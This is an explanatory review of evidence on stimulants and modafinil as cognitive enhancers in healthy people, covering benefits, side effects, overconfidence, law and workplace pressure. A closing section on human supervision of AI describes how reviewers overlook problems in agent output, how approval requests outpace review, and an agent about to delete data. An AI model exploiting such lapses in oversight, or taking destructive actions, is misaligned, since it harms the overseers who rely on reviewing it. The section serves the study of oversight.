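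The trial had only about 15 men in each combination of gene and drug, so it needs replication. Tolcapone also made the Met men worse at pressing the button for the digit currently on the screen, which takes no working memory, so part of the effect may have been on attention. The working memory result remained after Farrell and colleagues adjusted for this. Two earlier trials, with 22 or 23 such people each, did not find that tolcapone's effect on accuracy in this kind of test depended on the gene, but they did find differences in the same general direction on other measures, such as reaction time.

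The Met men's advantage on placebo is not reliable either, since many other studies and a meta-analysis have failed to find it. This counts against the theory less than it seems to, because people on opposite sides of the optimum can perform equally well. In the model, people at 0.8 and 1.2 both score 0.96. A drug that adds 0.2 would raise the first person's score to 1.00 and lower the second's to 0.84.

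The COMT gene seems to be a poor guide to how people respond to the drugs they take to study. *Genotype-Dependent Effects of COMT Inhibition on Cognitive Function* (2016) found that in mice, the gene influenced tolcapone's effect on an attention task but not amphetamine's. *Heritable Differences in Catecholamine Signaling Modulate Susceptibility to Trauma* (2019) summarises the evidence on methylphenidate for ADHD. A meta-analysis with 889 participants found that children with two copies of the Val variant responded better, but studies of adolescents and adults found no significant association.

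### Do weaker performers gain more?

Some trials suggest that these drugs help people with lower baseline ability more. Randall, Shneerson and File reported in 2005 that modafinil improved performance only in volunteers with lower IQs. In a 2009 experiment by Farah and colleagues, amphetamine helped weak performers find a word that links three others, but made strong performers worse at the task.

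These patterns can arise without any difference in brain chemistry. A ceiling effect can hide gains among strong performers, and regression to the mean can make the weakest performers seem to gain the most, which may have happened in the knapsack trial.

For years, many researchers explained these patterns by assuming that people with a small working memory make less dopamine in the striatum. If so, a five-minute memory test could replace a brain scan and show who would benefit from a drug. The assumption relied heavily on two scanning studies, with 11 and 22 participants. A correlation has to exceed about 0.6 with 11 participants, or 0.4 with 22, to be significant, so any significant result will look strong even if the true relation is weak.

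van den Bosch, Hezemans and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence for absence of links between striatal dopamine synthesis capacity and working*, memory capacity, scanned 94 healthy people and found almost no relation. The correlations between dopamine production and two memory tests ranged from −0.07 to 0.04, depending on the test and the part of the striatum. With 94 people, a correlation of 0.04 is compatible with a true value between about −0.16 and 0.24, so a weak link remains possible. It would be far too weak to show who should take a drug.

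This result does not refute the inverted U, because the scans measured how fast the striatum makes dopamine, not how much is active in the prefrontal cortex. But it removes a popular explanation of why people with small working memories might respond differently. *Effects of methylphenidate on reinforcement learning depend on working memory capacity* (2021) found such a difference, as predicted in its preregistration, and explained it this way. The difference could be real even if that explanation is wrong. *Neuropharmacology of language*, published in October 2026, still treats the link between working memory and responses to dopamine drugs as an open question.

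Studies that use scans to measure people's dopamine directly give better evidence that baseline chemistry matters. In *Striatal dopamine dissociates methylphenidate effects on value-based versus surprise-based reversal learning* (2022), volunteers had to learn when a rule had reversed. The effect of methylphenidate on their learning depended on how much dopamine their brains could make, and so did the effect of sulpiride, which blocks some dopamine receptors.

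*Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning* (2025) reports an experiment with 100 people, the same two drugs and a similar scan. People who made more dopamine learned better, and methylphenidate improved learning while sulpiride impaired it. This suggests most of the volunteers had less dopamine than was optimal for that task. These two studies and the one by van den Bosch and colleagues have such similar designs that they may share volunteers, in which case they are not independent evidence.

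So a stimulant's effect probably depends on the user's brain chemistry, at least for some kinds of learning. But nobody has a cheap and reliable way to measure that chemistry, and a high test score is not a good substitute.

### Arousal and reward instead of attention

Kay and colleagues offer a different explanation of who benefits. They used brain scans of 5,795 American children aged 8 to 11, 337 of whom had taken a prescribed stimulant that morning. The children lay still with no task while the scanner measured functional connectivity, which is how closely activity in different brain regions rises and falls together.

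Connectivity differed most in regions that control movement, where it also changes with how awake people are. The pattern in children on stimulants resembled the pattern in children who slept longer (r = 0.58). The movement regions also differed in their connections to networks involved in anticipating rewards and remembering useful actions. Kay and colleagues found no significant differences in the networks that researchers usually associate with attention and mental control.

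Children who take stimulants differ from other children in many ways, so the researchers ran several checks. They found no significant difference in 76 children who had a prescription but had not taken the drug that morning, or in 291 children who had taken an allergy medicine. They also scanned five healthy adults for around three hours each, partly after 40 mg of methylphenidate and partly without it. The adults showed the same main changes as the children. This supports the idea that the drug causes these changes, although five people are too few to rule out smaller effects elsewhere.

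The scans rule out a large effect on the attention networks. Kay and colleagues had a 95% chance of detecting effects as small as 0.13 to 0.17 standard deviations, and an earlier study had reported an effect of about 0.89. They may have missed smaller effects. Even among the connections that differed most, the typical difference was only about 0.17, though this figure is for single connections and is not strictly comparable with the others.

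If a drug makes people try harder on a test, their brain activity during the test will change for that reason alone, and it is hard to separate this from the drug's direct effect. Resting scans avoid this problem, but they don't measure how well anyone thinks. A drug could help cells in an attention network carry clearer signals without changing the network's connectivity, which is how closely its activity follows activity elsewhere in the brain. A change in connectivity also need not affect performance. Attention depends on more than the networks named after it, as Kay and colleagues acknowledge.

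The children were also scanned during a working memory test, when they did have to pay attention. The pattern was similar, and stimulants made no significant difference to how strongly the test activated the brain. However, only 109 children on stimulants had usable scans from this test.

The test scores and school grades are better evidence of ability. Children with ADHD did better on all the main measures if they had taken a stimulant. Children who slept less got better grades if they were on a stimulant, about as good as those of well-rested children who took nothing. Children who slept enough and did not have ADHD got no significant benefit except responding about 100 milliseconds faster on the working memory test.

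That last comparison is very uncertain, even though the study was large. The estimated effect of stimulants in these children was 0.09 points on a standard set of cognitive tests with a standard deviation of 10 points, but the standard error was 3.04. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a loss of 0.6 standard deviations to a gain of 0.6, a range that includes every average gain in the adult trials of methylphenidate. Few children without ADHD take stimulants, and those who do may have problems that led a doctor to prescribe them.

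Kay and colleagues conclude that stimulants make people more awake and make dull tasks feel more worthwhile, but don't make people more able. This fits the knapsack and chess trials, in which people on stimulants worked longer. It would also explain why people gain more from stimulants after a bad night's sleep than after a good one. Someone who is already alert and interested needs neither effect, so they may gain little even if their dopamine is below the optimum.

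### Focus against flexibility

More persistence is not always better. Suppose someone looking for ideas has several approaches to try. Each approach yields five ideas in the first ten minutes, four in the second ten, one in the third ten and none after that. Switching to a new approach takes ten minutes.

| Minutes on each approach | Ideas from each approach | Ideas per hour, including switching time |
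|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 20 | 9 | 18 |
| 30 | 10 | 15 |
| 40 | 10 | 12 |

A drug that makes people stay with each approach for ten minutes longer would help someone who usually gives up after ten minutes, but harm someone who already switches at the best time. Performance would then follow an inverted U as persistence increases, whatever the underlying brain chemistry. So when strong performers get worse on a stimulant, we can't infer that they have too much dopamine, because the drug may just have made them too persistent for the task.

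Improving one ability can also weaken another. In a simple model, the brain divides ten units of a limited resource between focus and awareness of the surroundings, and the benefit of each is the square root of its share. An equal split gives a total benefit of 4.47. If a drug moves two units to focus, the benefit of focus rises by 0.41 but the benefit of awareness falls by 0.50, so the total drops. Each extra unit adds less benefit than the one before, so any move away from the best split takes more from one ability than it adds to the other.

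Real examples of such trade-offs are harder to establish. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) mentions the "Doogie" mice, which scientists engineered to have better memories but which were also more sensitive to pain. In people, a few studies have found that modafinil impairs creative thinking, but the evidence is weak. A trial that measures only focus would miss such side effects.

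### The evolutionary argument

If a small chemical change could make people much smarter, we would expect evolution to have made it already. Yudkowsky (1996) stated this idea as a rule in *Algernon's Law*: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The law is named after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically raised intelligence does not last.

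Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, turned the idea into a question to ask about any proposed enhancement: why have we not already evolved to be that way? The argument has these steps:

1. Greater intelligence helped our ancestors survive and have children, other things being equal.
2. A genetic change could have had the same effect as the drug.
3. Evolution had enough time to find this change and spread it.
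4. If the change had no serious drawback, most people would therefore have it by now.
5. Most people do not have it, so it probably had a drawback for our ancestors.

The conclusion is about our ancestors' reproduction. To show that a drug is a bad idea now, one would also have to show that the drawback still exists and that we care about it.

The argument applies well to drugs that simply raise dopamine. The body makes its own dopamine and could easily make more or break it down more slowly. The Met variant of the COMT gene already slows its breakdown, yet the Val variant is also common. Neither variant may be better overall, or the difference could have hardly mattered for survival.

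The assumption about time is weaker. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1%. It would take 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of the population to half of it. At 25 years per generation, that is 230,000 years, during which the environment could change several times. (They call the mutation recessive, but the figure is right for one that helps even in a single copy. A recessive mutation helps only people with two copies, who would be extremely rare at first, so it would need about ten million generations.)

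The first step is also open to doubt. Tsvi, a writer on the online forum LessWrong, states the rule more carefully, saying that a change evolution could have made but didn't must be neutral or harmful for reproduction. If slightly better abstract reasoning made no difference to how many children people had, evolution would not have favoured it, so it need not have a hidden drawback. One commenter on Tsvi's post objects that the argument also assumes human intelligence had reached a stable level, when it may still have been rising as modern conditions arrived.

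Powell and Buchanan criticise Bostrom and Sandberg's approach for assuming that evolution produces optimal designs. Bostrom and colleagues reply that overestimating evolution only makes their test too strict, so an enhancement that passes it deserves more confidence. This is a good defence of using the test to find promising enhancements, but not of using it to dismiss others, because a test that is too strict will also reject good ones.

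### When the argument fails

**Changed environments.** The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy. Extra mental activity could be dangerous when food was scarce, but most people in rich countries can now easily get the calories. Mental demands have changed too. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that our ancestors had to keep watching for predators and enemies, while an office worker has to concentrate on a spreadsheet for hours. They think methylphenidate and amphetamine may shift the balance from awareness of the surroundings towards focus.

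In the square-root example, if focus matters twice as much as awareness, moving two units from awareness to focus raises the total benefit from 6.71 to 7.02. The same shift lowered the total when the two mattered equally. A drug could therefore help without contradicting evolutionary theory, but the stimulants' modest trial results are better evidence on whether any drug does.

Caffeine and modafinil pass this test less easily, because people often use them to stay awake. We could now do with less sleep if it only saved energy, but it has other functions that scientists do not fully understand. Bostrom and colleagues therefore advise caution about drugs that replace it.

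**Goals that evolution did not select for.** Evolution favours traits that leave more descendants, which is often not what people want, as their use of contraceptives shows. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to boredom and burnout, which may have kept our ancestors from spending energy on things that didn't help them reproduce. Someone who wants to spend ten years on a mathematical problem might be glad to do without them. If stimulants mainly make dull work feel worthwhile, as Kay and colleagues believe, they may provide a kind of motivation for which there was little selection pressure.

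Evolution could not reach some changes because natural selection works through small steps, each of which has to be at least tolerable. The human appendix may survive for this reason. It can become fatally infected, but a smaller appendix gets infected more often, so evolution could not shrink it gradually. A surgeon can remove it in one operation. Evolution also could not have built silicon chips into the brain.

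This exception rarely applies to existing drugs, because most of them raise or lower the activity of systems that the body already regulates. Bostrom and colleagues warn that the exception holds only if evolution could not have made the drug and had no other way to get the same effect. But evolution could not time an effect for tomorrow's exam. Someone who takes a drug for a single afternoon may get the benefit when it matters and avoid some of the drawbacks of having the same brain state all the time.

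### Is there a fixed ceiling?

None of these arguments establishes a fixed upper limit on performance. The inverted U describes what happens when one chemical changes and everything else stays the same. Performance in the model never exceeds 1 only because the formula sets that maximum. A drug that raises dopamine moves people along the curve. Training, or a drug with a different target, might raise the whole curve, but we can't learn whether that is possible from experiments with dopamine.

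The evolutionary argument implies that improvements will have drawbacks, but not that they are impossible. Yudkowsky calls his law a tool and says it has exceptions. The law concerns simple and major enhancements, so it does not rule out a gain of a few tenths of a standard deviation on a memory test. It does suggest that a pill is unlikely to greatly improve reasoning without drawbacks, especially if the pill only increases a chemical that the brain could easily make more of.

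People also differ widely in memory and reasoning, so the average brain is not at the limit of what a human brain can do. But those differences build up over years of development and learning, and raising the level of a chemical messenger for a few hours is unlikely to reproduce them.

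## Side effects, dependence and misjudging one's own performance

Stimulants help rested people so little that even mild side effects can outweigh the benefit. Loss of appetite, poor sleep, anxiety and a faster heartbeat are common. Psychosis and severe skin reactions are rare, and nearly all the data on how often they occur come from patients. Some people on stimulants overrate their own performance, but trials have given conflicting results about when this happens.

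### Common side effects

The most precise figures come from the trials that companies ran to get the drugs approved. The American prescribing information describes trials of Concerta (slow-release methylphenidate) in adults with ADHD and of Provigil (modafinil) in people with narcolepsy and other sleep disorders. The table shows the share of patients who reported each problem.

| | Methylphenidate / placebo | Modafinil / placebo |
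|---|---|---|
| Less appetite | 25% / 7% | 4% / 1% |
| Insomnia | 12% / 6% | 5% / 1% |
| Anxiety | 8% / 2% | 5% / 1% |
| Headache | 22% / 16% | 34% / 23% |
| Nausea | 13% / 3% | 11% / 3% |

Judging by the difference from placebo, methylphenidate reduced appetite in about 18 patients in 100 and sleep in about 6 in 100. These side effects could be more or less common in healthy users. The patients took the drugs every day for weeks, which gave side effects more time to appear, but modafinil may be less likely to keep someone with narcolepsy awake at night than someone who sleeps normally.

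The trials in healthy people are much smaller. In *Beyond attention*, the trial of methylphenidate and honesty, one of 50 people on methylphenidate, three of 53 on atomoxetine (another ADHD drug) and nobody on placebo dropped out because of nausea. Repantis and colleagues reported that men tolerated methylphenidate, modafinil and caffeine well, but only 16 men took each drug.

Trials of modafinil in pilots have had mixed results on side effects. USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, found that vertigo, nausea and dizziness were the most frequent, and that they caused the most trouble in the flight simulator. Some of this might not happen in a real aircraft. The Belgian student pilots tested by Van Cutsem and colleagues had no more side effects on modafinil than on placebo, and their heart rate and blood pressure did not change, but with 11 pilots the trial could only have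 detected large differences. In a 2003 trial, modafinil did not improve rested students' thinking, but it affected how they rated bodily signs of anxiety, such as shaking and palpitations.

Amphetamine clearly affects heart rate and blood pressure. In *Neurocognitive, Autonomic, and Mood Effects of Adderall*, 13 healthy students took 30 mg of mixed amphetamine salts and a placebo on different days. The peak effect on heart rate was 1.25 standard deviations, and the effects on systolic and diastolic blood pressure were 1.05 and 0.86. The largest effect on test scores was 0.73, for steadier response times, and most others were 0.3 or smaller. Methylphenidate also changed heart rate and blood pressure in the exam trial.

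A rise like this is unlikely to harm a healthy 20-year-old in one afternoon, but it may matter over years. In *Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder Medications and Long-Term Risk of Cardiovascular Diseases*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared Swedish ADHD patients who had heart or blood vessel disease with those who did not. Patients who had taken ADHD drugs for more than five years had 23% higher odds of such disease than those who had taken none, mainly because more of them had high blood pressure or diseased arteries. The researchers adjusted for other differences between patients but could not rule out that people with more severe ADHD both took the drugs for longer and lived less healthily.

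### Psychosis and severe skin reactions

Trials of healthy volunteers are far too small to detect rare harms. If a harm affects a proportion *p* of users, the chance of seeing no case among *n* people is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A trial of 40 people that finds no serious harm is therefore compatible with a serious harm that affects up to one user in 13.

Psychosis means losing touch with reality, for example by hearing voices or believing in a plot. Schifano and colleagues connect excessive dopamine with paranoid thinking and impulsive behaviour, so a link between amphetamine and psychosis is plausible. *Psychosis with Methylphenidate or Amphetamine in Patients with ADHD* (Moran and colleagues, 2019) used insurance records to follow about 222,000 patients aged 13 to 25 who had just started one of the two drugs. New psychosis appeared in 0.21% of those on amphetamine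 and 0.10% of those on methylphenidate, and the hazard ratio for amphetamine compared with methylphenidate was 1.65 (1.31 to 2.09).

That study had no group without a drug, so it can't show how much either drug adds to the ordinary risk. *Risk of Incident Psychosis and Mania With Prescription Amphetamines* (2024), a later study by Moran's group, included one. Hospital patients with a first episode of psychosis or mania had 2.7 times the odds of having taken prescribed amphetamine in the past month as other psychiatric patients, and 5.3 times the odds of having taken the highest doses. The study found no increase for methylphenidate. The higher ratio at the highest doses makes it more likely that amphetamine causes some of these episodes, although a patient in the early stages of mania might also seek out a higher dose.

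The main worry with modafinil is Stevens–Johnson syndrome, a potentially fatal reaction in which the skin blisters and peels. The drug's warnings also cover toxic epidermal necrolysis, a more severe form of the disease. According to the American prescribing information, 13 of 1,585 children in trials (0.8%) stopped taking modafinil because of a rash, and one of them may have had Stevens–Johnson syndrome. None of 4,264 adults had a serious rash. By the calculation above, the adult risk could still be as high as one in 1,400. The true risk is probably far lower, since the syndrome affects only one or two people per million each year in the general population. However, doctors have reported cases in adults on modafinil since it went on sale.

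### Dependence and long-term use

A drug that feels good gives people a reason to take it again, whether or not it helps them think. The 13 students felt much more "high" on mixed amphetamine salts than on placebo (by 1.04 standard deviations). *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* (Batistela, Bueno and colleagues, 2016) tested 36 students and graduates on 10, 20 or 40 mg of methylphenidate or a placebo. Neither attention nor memory detectably improved at any dose, but people reported greater wellbeing on 40 mg than on placebo.

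Most people who misuse prescription stimulants do not become addicted. In American surveys from 2015 and 2016, about 2.1% of adults had misused one in the past year (Compton and colleagues, 2018, *Prevalence and Correlates of Prescription Stimulant Use, Misuse, Use Disorders, and Motivations for Misuse*). About 0.2% of adults, or a little under one in ten of those who had misused the drugs, had a use disorder, meaning that they had lost control of their use or that it was harming their lives. These figures include people who took the drugs to get high as well as those who took them to help with work, and many had taken them only a few times, so they don't measure the risk for someone who starts taking a tablet every day.

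There is less evidence for modafinil, and reviewers describe it differently. Fan and colleagues write that long-term use leads to no dependence, but they also list potential for abuse among its side effects. *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy* also mentions a possible risk of addiction. Both claims could be true if a few people misuse modafinil while most patients can stop without difficulty. Modafinil acts on dopamine, so some risk would not be surprising.

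Hardly anyone has tested what happens to healthy adults who take these drugs every day for years. Nearly all the trials in rested people used single doses, so it is unclear whether the small benefits last, whether users need increasing doses to get them, and whether the rise in blood pressure persists. Long-term data from patients are only a rough guide, since doctors adjust patients' doses and check their health.

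The volunteers were also healthier than many users. The Philadelphia trial of amphetamine described below excluded anyone with high blood pressure, a psychiatric illness or previous stimulant use. A student with panic attacks who takes a friend's tablets may react differently. People who buy online may not get the drug they ordered. *The Dark Side of “Smart Drugs”* (Ingegneri, Smeriglio and colleagues, 2025) reports that Italian authorities identified about 500 websites selling illicit substances and permanently closed 64% of them.

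### How lost sleep cancels the benefit

A stimulant that is still in the blood at bedtime can keep its user awake. The share of a dose that remains after some hours is roughly

0.5^(hours / half-life)

The table applies this to an 11 p.m. bedtime, using half-lives of 2.5 hours for methylphenidate, 5 for caffeine, 10 for amphetamine and 13.5 for modafinil. It does not account for the time a capsule takes to dissolve.

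| | Left from a dose at 8 a.m. | Left from a dose at 4 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | 2% | 14% |
| Caffeine | 13% | 38% |
| Amphetamine | 35% | 62% |
| Modafinil | 46% | 70% |

Suppose a rested person gains 0.12 standard deviations in performance from modafinil, the average that Roberts and colleagues found, and then sleeps badly. If tiredness lowers the next day's performance by 0.20, the net loss over the two days is 0.08. The loss could be larger for someone who was studying, because sleep helps the brain consolidate what it has just learned.

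The person may not notice this. On the second day they are tired, and another dose helps, since stimulants do much more for tired people than for rested ones. The drug then seems to work better than before, although part of its effect is to reverse the tiredness caused by the previous dose. Regular coffee drinkers can be misled in a similar way when caffeine relieves their withdrawal.

How often modafinil causes sleep loss is uncertain. Only a minority of patients in the approval trials reported insomnia, so many users would lose no sleep. USAARL found that modafinil did not disrupt pilots' recovery sleep, and the Belgian pilots reported no disruption either. But all these pilots had been awake for at least a whole night, which makes it easy to fall asleep. Someone who takes modafinil on an ordinary day has much less sleep pressure, so the drug may be more likely to keep them awake.

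### Amphetamine and the feeling of doing well

During the Second World War, doctors noticed that soldiers on amphetamine judged its effects more favourably than the people testing them did. In a 1964 trial by Smith and Beecher, people took a calculus test on amphetamine or placebo. Both groups overestimated how well they had done, but the amphetamine group overestimated by more.

Ilieva, Boland and Farah (2012), in *Objective and subjective cognitive enhancing effects of mixed amphetamine salts*, tested whether people also credit the drug with improving their performance. In their crossover trial in Philadelphia, 46 rested adults aged 21 to 30 took 20 mg of the salts and, at a different time, a placebo. Tests of memory, inhibitory control, creativity and reasoning, along with questions from the American college entrance exam, gave 13 scores. None was significantly better on the drug than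 on the placebo.

After most of the tests, participants rated how the capsule had affected their performance, on a scale where 50 meant no effect and 75 meant "somewhat improved". The average rating was 55.2 on amphetamine and 50.3 on placebo (p = 0.05), so participants on amphetamine believed, on average, that it helped slightly. Ratings also varied much more on amphetamine, with a standard deviation of 14.9 compared with 4.0 on placebo. Some participants must have thought the drug helped them a good deal, and others that it made them worse.

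The trial does not settle whether participants were wrong to believe the drug had helped them. It had a 95% chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 on any one test but could easily have missed an effect of 0.1 or 0.2, and a slight real benefit would justify a rating slightly above 50. Those who felt most enhanced had not improved more, which is stronger evidence against the participants' judgement. The correlation between perceived gain and a combined score for actual gain was −0.06. One of 11 separate tests did show a significant correlation (0.33), but that could easily be chance. But each person took each test only once on the drug and once on placebo, so their measured gains were mostly noise, which would hide a real correlation.

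*Neurocognitive, Autonomic, and Mood Effects of Adderall* tested the same question and found no significant effect on students' ratings, which averaged 47.5 on the drug and 44.4 on placebo. This difference of about three points is close to the five points in Philadelphia, and a trial with 13 students had little chance of detecting either, so the two results do not conflict. The students also tended to rate their everyday self-control slightly lower on the drug, which does not suggest inflated confidence.

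Expectation may explain some of the perceived benefit, and perhaps some real improvement. Researchers can separate its effect from the drug's chemical effect with a balanced placebo design, in which some people who expect the drug get a placebo and some who expect a placebo get the drug. *Placebo- and Nocebo-Effects in Cognitive Neuroenhancement* describes one such trial, by Cropsey and colleagues, in which amphetamine salts improved students' scores on only 2 of 31 subtests. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results among that many subtests.

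### Modafinil and overconfidence

Researchers can measure overconfidence by asking people how sure they are after each answer. Someone who is 80% sure on average and gets 70% right is overconfident by 10 percentage points. People whose confidence matches their accuracy are well calibrated, even if they get many answers wrong.

Baranski and Pigeau (1997) kept people awake for 64 hours and tested them on mental addition and a visual judgement task. Those given 300 mg of modafinil overestimated how well they were doing, especially two to four hours after a dose. Those given 20 mg of amphetamine or a placebo judged themselves accurately throughout, even though the placebo group's performance declined badly. This appears to be the experiment described in *Modafinil, d-amphetamine and placebo during 64 hours of sustained mental work. I* (1995), which had 41 military volunteers. If so, only about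 14 people took each drug.

A driving study suggests the same, though less clearly. In *Effects of modafinil on simulator driving and self-assessment of driving* (2008), 16 people stayed up all night twice and took 300 mg of modafinil or a placebo in the early hours. Modafinil improved their lane keeping more than it improved their speed control, their reaction time or how often they left the road. They also rated their own driving more highly on modafinil, which was partly justified because their driving had improved. The paper concludes only that modafinil may have made them overconfident on short trips.

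Modafinil did not clearly make rested people overconfident. In *Effects of modafinil on cognitive and meta-cognitive performance*, Baranski, Pigeau and colleagues (2004) gave each of 18 rested adults about 300 mg of modafinil and a placebo. Participants judged their single answers accurately on both the drug and the placebo. When they rated whole tasks, they tended towards overconfidence on modafinil, but the effect was not statistically significant. Either the drug makes people overconfident only when they are short of sleep, or it has a small effect in everyone that a study of 18 people could not detect.

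Lower doses may also be less likely to cause overconfidence. Both studies that found signs of it used 300 mg, whereas the aircrew trials used 200 mg doses. For the reasons given earlier, the student pilots' self-ratings do not show whether 200 mg has the same effect. It is also unclear how sleep loss alone affects people's judgement of their own performance. *The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements* describes the existing studies as few and conflicting.

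High doses of modafinil may make people overconfident after a sleepless night, though the evidence is modest. This matters because the people most likely to take the drug must decide whether they are still fit to drive, fly or operate. Someone whose reactions improve by a third but who feels fully recovered may take on work they would otherwise have left to a rested colleague.

### A drug that made people more honest

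Side effects on conduct can also be favourable. *Beyond attention*, published in April 2026, tested whether methylphenidate changes how often people cheat. The 151 people in the analysis took either 30 mg of methylphenidate, 60 mg of atomoxetine or a placebo. Atomoxetine directly blocks the reuptake of noradrenaline but not of dopamine, so a difference between the two drugs' effects would have suggested that dopamine was responsible.

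Each person sat alone in a room, rolled a die under a cup 25 times and typed in each result. Before each roll, the computer showed the three numbers that would win £1. Nobody could check individual rolls, but an honest group should report wins on about 50% of them.

| | Reported wins | Share of losing rolls reported as wins |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 61.0% | 22% |
| Atomoxetine | 56.7% | 13% |
| Methylphenidate | 53.7% | 7% |

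The last column assumes that nobody hid a win. If people lie about a share *m* of their losing rolls, they report 50% + *m* × 50% wins, so 61% implies that *m* is 22%. (The paper describes this as 22% of all responses, but only half the rolls lose, so people lied about roughly 11% of all their rolls.)

People on methylphenidate reported significantly fewer wins than those on placebo (p = 0.039 after correction for three comparisons). Based on the published statistics, the true difference could be from about 2 to 13 percentage points. The paper's simulation, in which honest players almost never produced a gap this large, overstates the evidence because people differ in how much they cheat, and one group may have included more cheaters by chance.

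The drug's effect remained after the researchers adjusted for attention, mood, willingness to take risks, patience and generosity to charities. It also did not depend on which drug people thought they had taken, and their guesses were no better than chance. The role of dopamine is still unclear because methylphenidate and atomoxetine did not differ significantly.

One trial with a p-value of 0.039 needs replication, and the only earlier study, of 22 boys with ADHD, if anything found the opposite. Boys who took methylphenidate on the first day of testing cheated more on schoolwork. Still, the trial's result is a reason not to assume that every unexpected effect of a stimulant is bad. When the researchers described the experiment to 575 Americans and paid them for correct predictions, only 11.7% predicted that cheating would fall by more than five percentage points. People who had taken enhancers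 did not predict significantly differently from those who hadn't.

### Legal status

Most countries treat amphetamine and methylphenidate more strictly than modafinil because people abuse them more. In the United States, both are in Schedule II, the most restricted class of drugs that doctors can prescribe, while modafinil is in the less restricted Schedule IV. Sahakian and colleagues mistakenly list the United States among the countries that do not schedule modafinil. In Britain, it is a crime to possess amphetamine or methylphenidate without a prescription, but for modafinil only supplying it without one is illegal.

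German law has a similar split. Amphetamine and methylphenidate fall under the Narcotics Act, modafinil is an ordinary prescription drug, and caffeine tablets need no prescription. *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy* reports that the law largely leaves people who take any of these drugs for enhancement unpunished. It suggests that criminal rules could be justified where users put others at risk, as doctors and bus drivers might if a drug led them to make mistakes. But a tired driver is also dangerous, and a stimulant may make that driver safer.

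### Pressure to take the drugs at work

Surveys by a German health insurer found that 5% of workers aged 20 to 50 in 2009, and 6.7% in 2015, had taken prescription drugs to improve their thinking or mood without a medical need. Many respondents thought the demands of a job could justify this. Schifano and colleagues cite a survey in which 35% of 370 Israeli hospital doctors in training had misused enhancers. The survey linked the very high misuse of methylphenidate to stress and long hours.

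Workers can feel pressure to take a drug even if their employer doesn't order them to. Suppose two equally good colleagues compete for one promotion, and a stimulant would raise either one's chance from 50% to 60% if the other took nothing. Each has a reason to take it. If both do, their chances return to 50%, and both have the side effects. A worker who would rather not take the drug, but whose colleague does, has to accept either the side effects or a 40% chance.

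Defenders of free choice reply that the law should forbid coercion, not the drug. Greely, Sahakian and colleagues (2008) argued in *Towards responsible use of cognitive-enhancing drugs by the healthy* that competent adults should be free to use enhancers, and that policies should protect people from being forced to. A ban would also stop people who want the drug for their own reasons. Workers already compete by giving up evenings and sleep, which is not obviously healthier than taking the drug.

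This is a good answer to an employer who demands that staff take a drug, but it applies less well to the two colleagues, since nobody is forcing them. If stimulants add as little to a rested person's work as the trials suggest, a worker who refuses them loses little. That worker may still feel pressure to take them, because the pressure depends on what people believe, and users who feel sharper will tell their colleagues that the drugs work.

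## Whether drugs could help people supervise AI systems

A stimulant might help someone stay alert while watching an AI system, especially at night. There is much less reason to expect it to help with checking difficult work or judging research. No published trial appears to have tested a cognitive enhancer on people who supervise AI. On plausible assumptions, adding a second reviewer would catch far more errors than giving the first one a drug, but it would require more staff.

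### The tasks and the closest evidence

People can oversee an AI system during its design, while it runs, or afterwards by inspecting its work, according to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025). The overseers are usually experts in the subject, who can tell whether an answer is right, or people specially trained to spot AI failures. They do at least four tasks, and the evidence on drugs differs for each.

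| Task | Example | Closest drug evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Watching for rare problems | Reading a long activity log for one alarming action | Tests of sustained attention, in rested and in tired people |
| Checking code or arguments | Finding the faulty step in a long program or proof | Logic puzzles, knapsack problems, exam questions that need inference |
| Judging research | Choosing which of two safety projects to pursue | A few tests of planning and decision-making |
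| Deciding when to intervene | Stopping an agent that may be about to delete data | Tests of inhibitory control and confidence, tired doctors' decisions |

The closest experiment to a direct test used oxytocin, a hormone that researchers have linked to trust, though people don't usually take it to improve their thinking. 84 healthy men did a pattern-recognition task with advice from an automated agent, which appeared as a computer, an avatar or a human. The advice was right either every time or half the time. Oxytocin made the men trust and follow the avatar more, but hardly changed how they responded to the computer or the human.

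This evidence only weakly supports using a drug. *Oxytocin Facilitates Social Learning by Promoting Conformity to Trusted Individuals*, a 2019 review, concludes that the evidence makes it hard to argue that oxytocin directly increases trust. Supervisors also don't need to trust the machine more, since more trust helps only when the machine is right.

### Watching for rare problems

People miss more rare signals the longer they watch for them, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* (Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues, 2019) cites a study in which people's detection of targets fell by 15% within 30 minutes on a monotonous task.

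There are two main explanations for why people get worse at monitoring over time. According to overload theory, watching is hard work that uses up mental resources, while according to underload theory, it is so dull that attention drifts. If Kay and colleagues are right that stimulants make dull tasks feel more worthwhile, the drugs should help most where boredom is the problem.

The best evidence for a benefit is methylphenidate's average effect of 0.42 on sustained attention in rested people. But an average over a whole test doesn't show whether the drug slows the decline in attention or only makes people slightly better from the start. A benefit in a short laboratory test also may not last through an eight-hour shift. The signals in those tests are easy to recognise, whereas a dangerous command in a log may look ordinary to someone who doesn't understand what it does.

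People also miss problems in AI output for reasons other than fading attention. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), researchers interviewed people about how they oversee AI agents. Interviewees checked less when the stakes seemed low, they were short of time, the task bored them or they were confident in the AI. Some kept working with the agent without thinking about the content of its work, and looked only at whether it had finished or whether the application ran. Several didn't notice they were doing this until something went wrong.

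A stimulant might make the task less boring, but it wouldn't give anyone more time, correct a wrong belief about the stakes or make the AI more reliable. In many cases people had also decided to check less so they could attend to something else, which is often sensible.

The amount of output is also a problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents can act faster than people can review their actions, and that repeated approval requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex. A reviewer who gets 480 requests in an eight-hour day has one minute for each. If the number doubles, the reviewer has 30 seconds for each, and being more alert makes up for little of the lost time.

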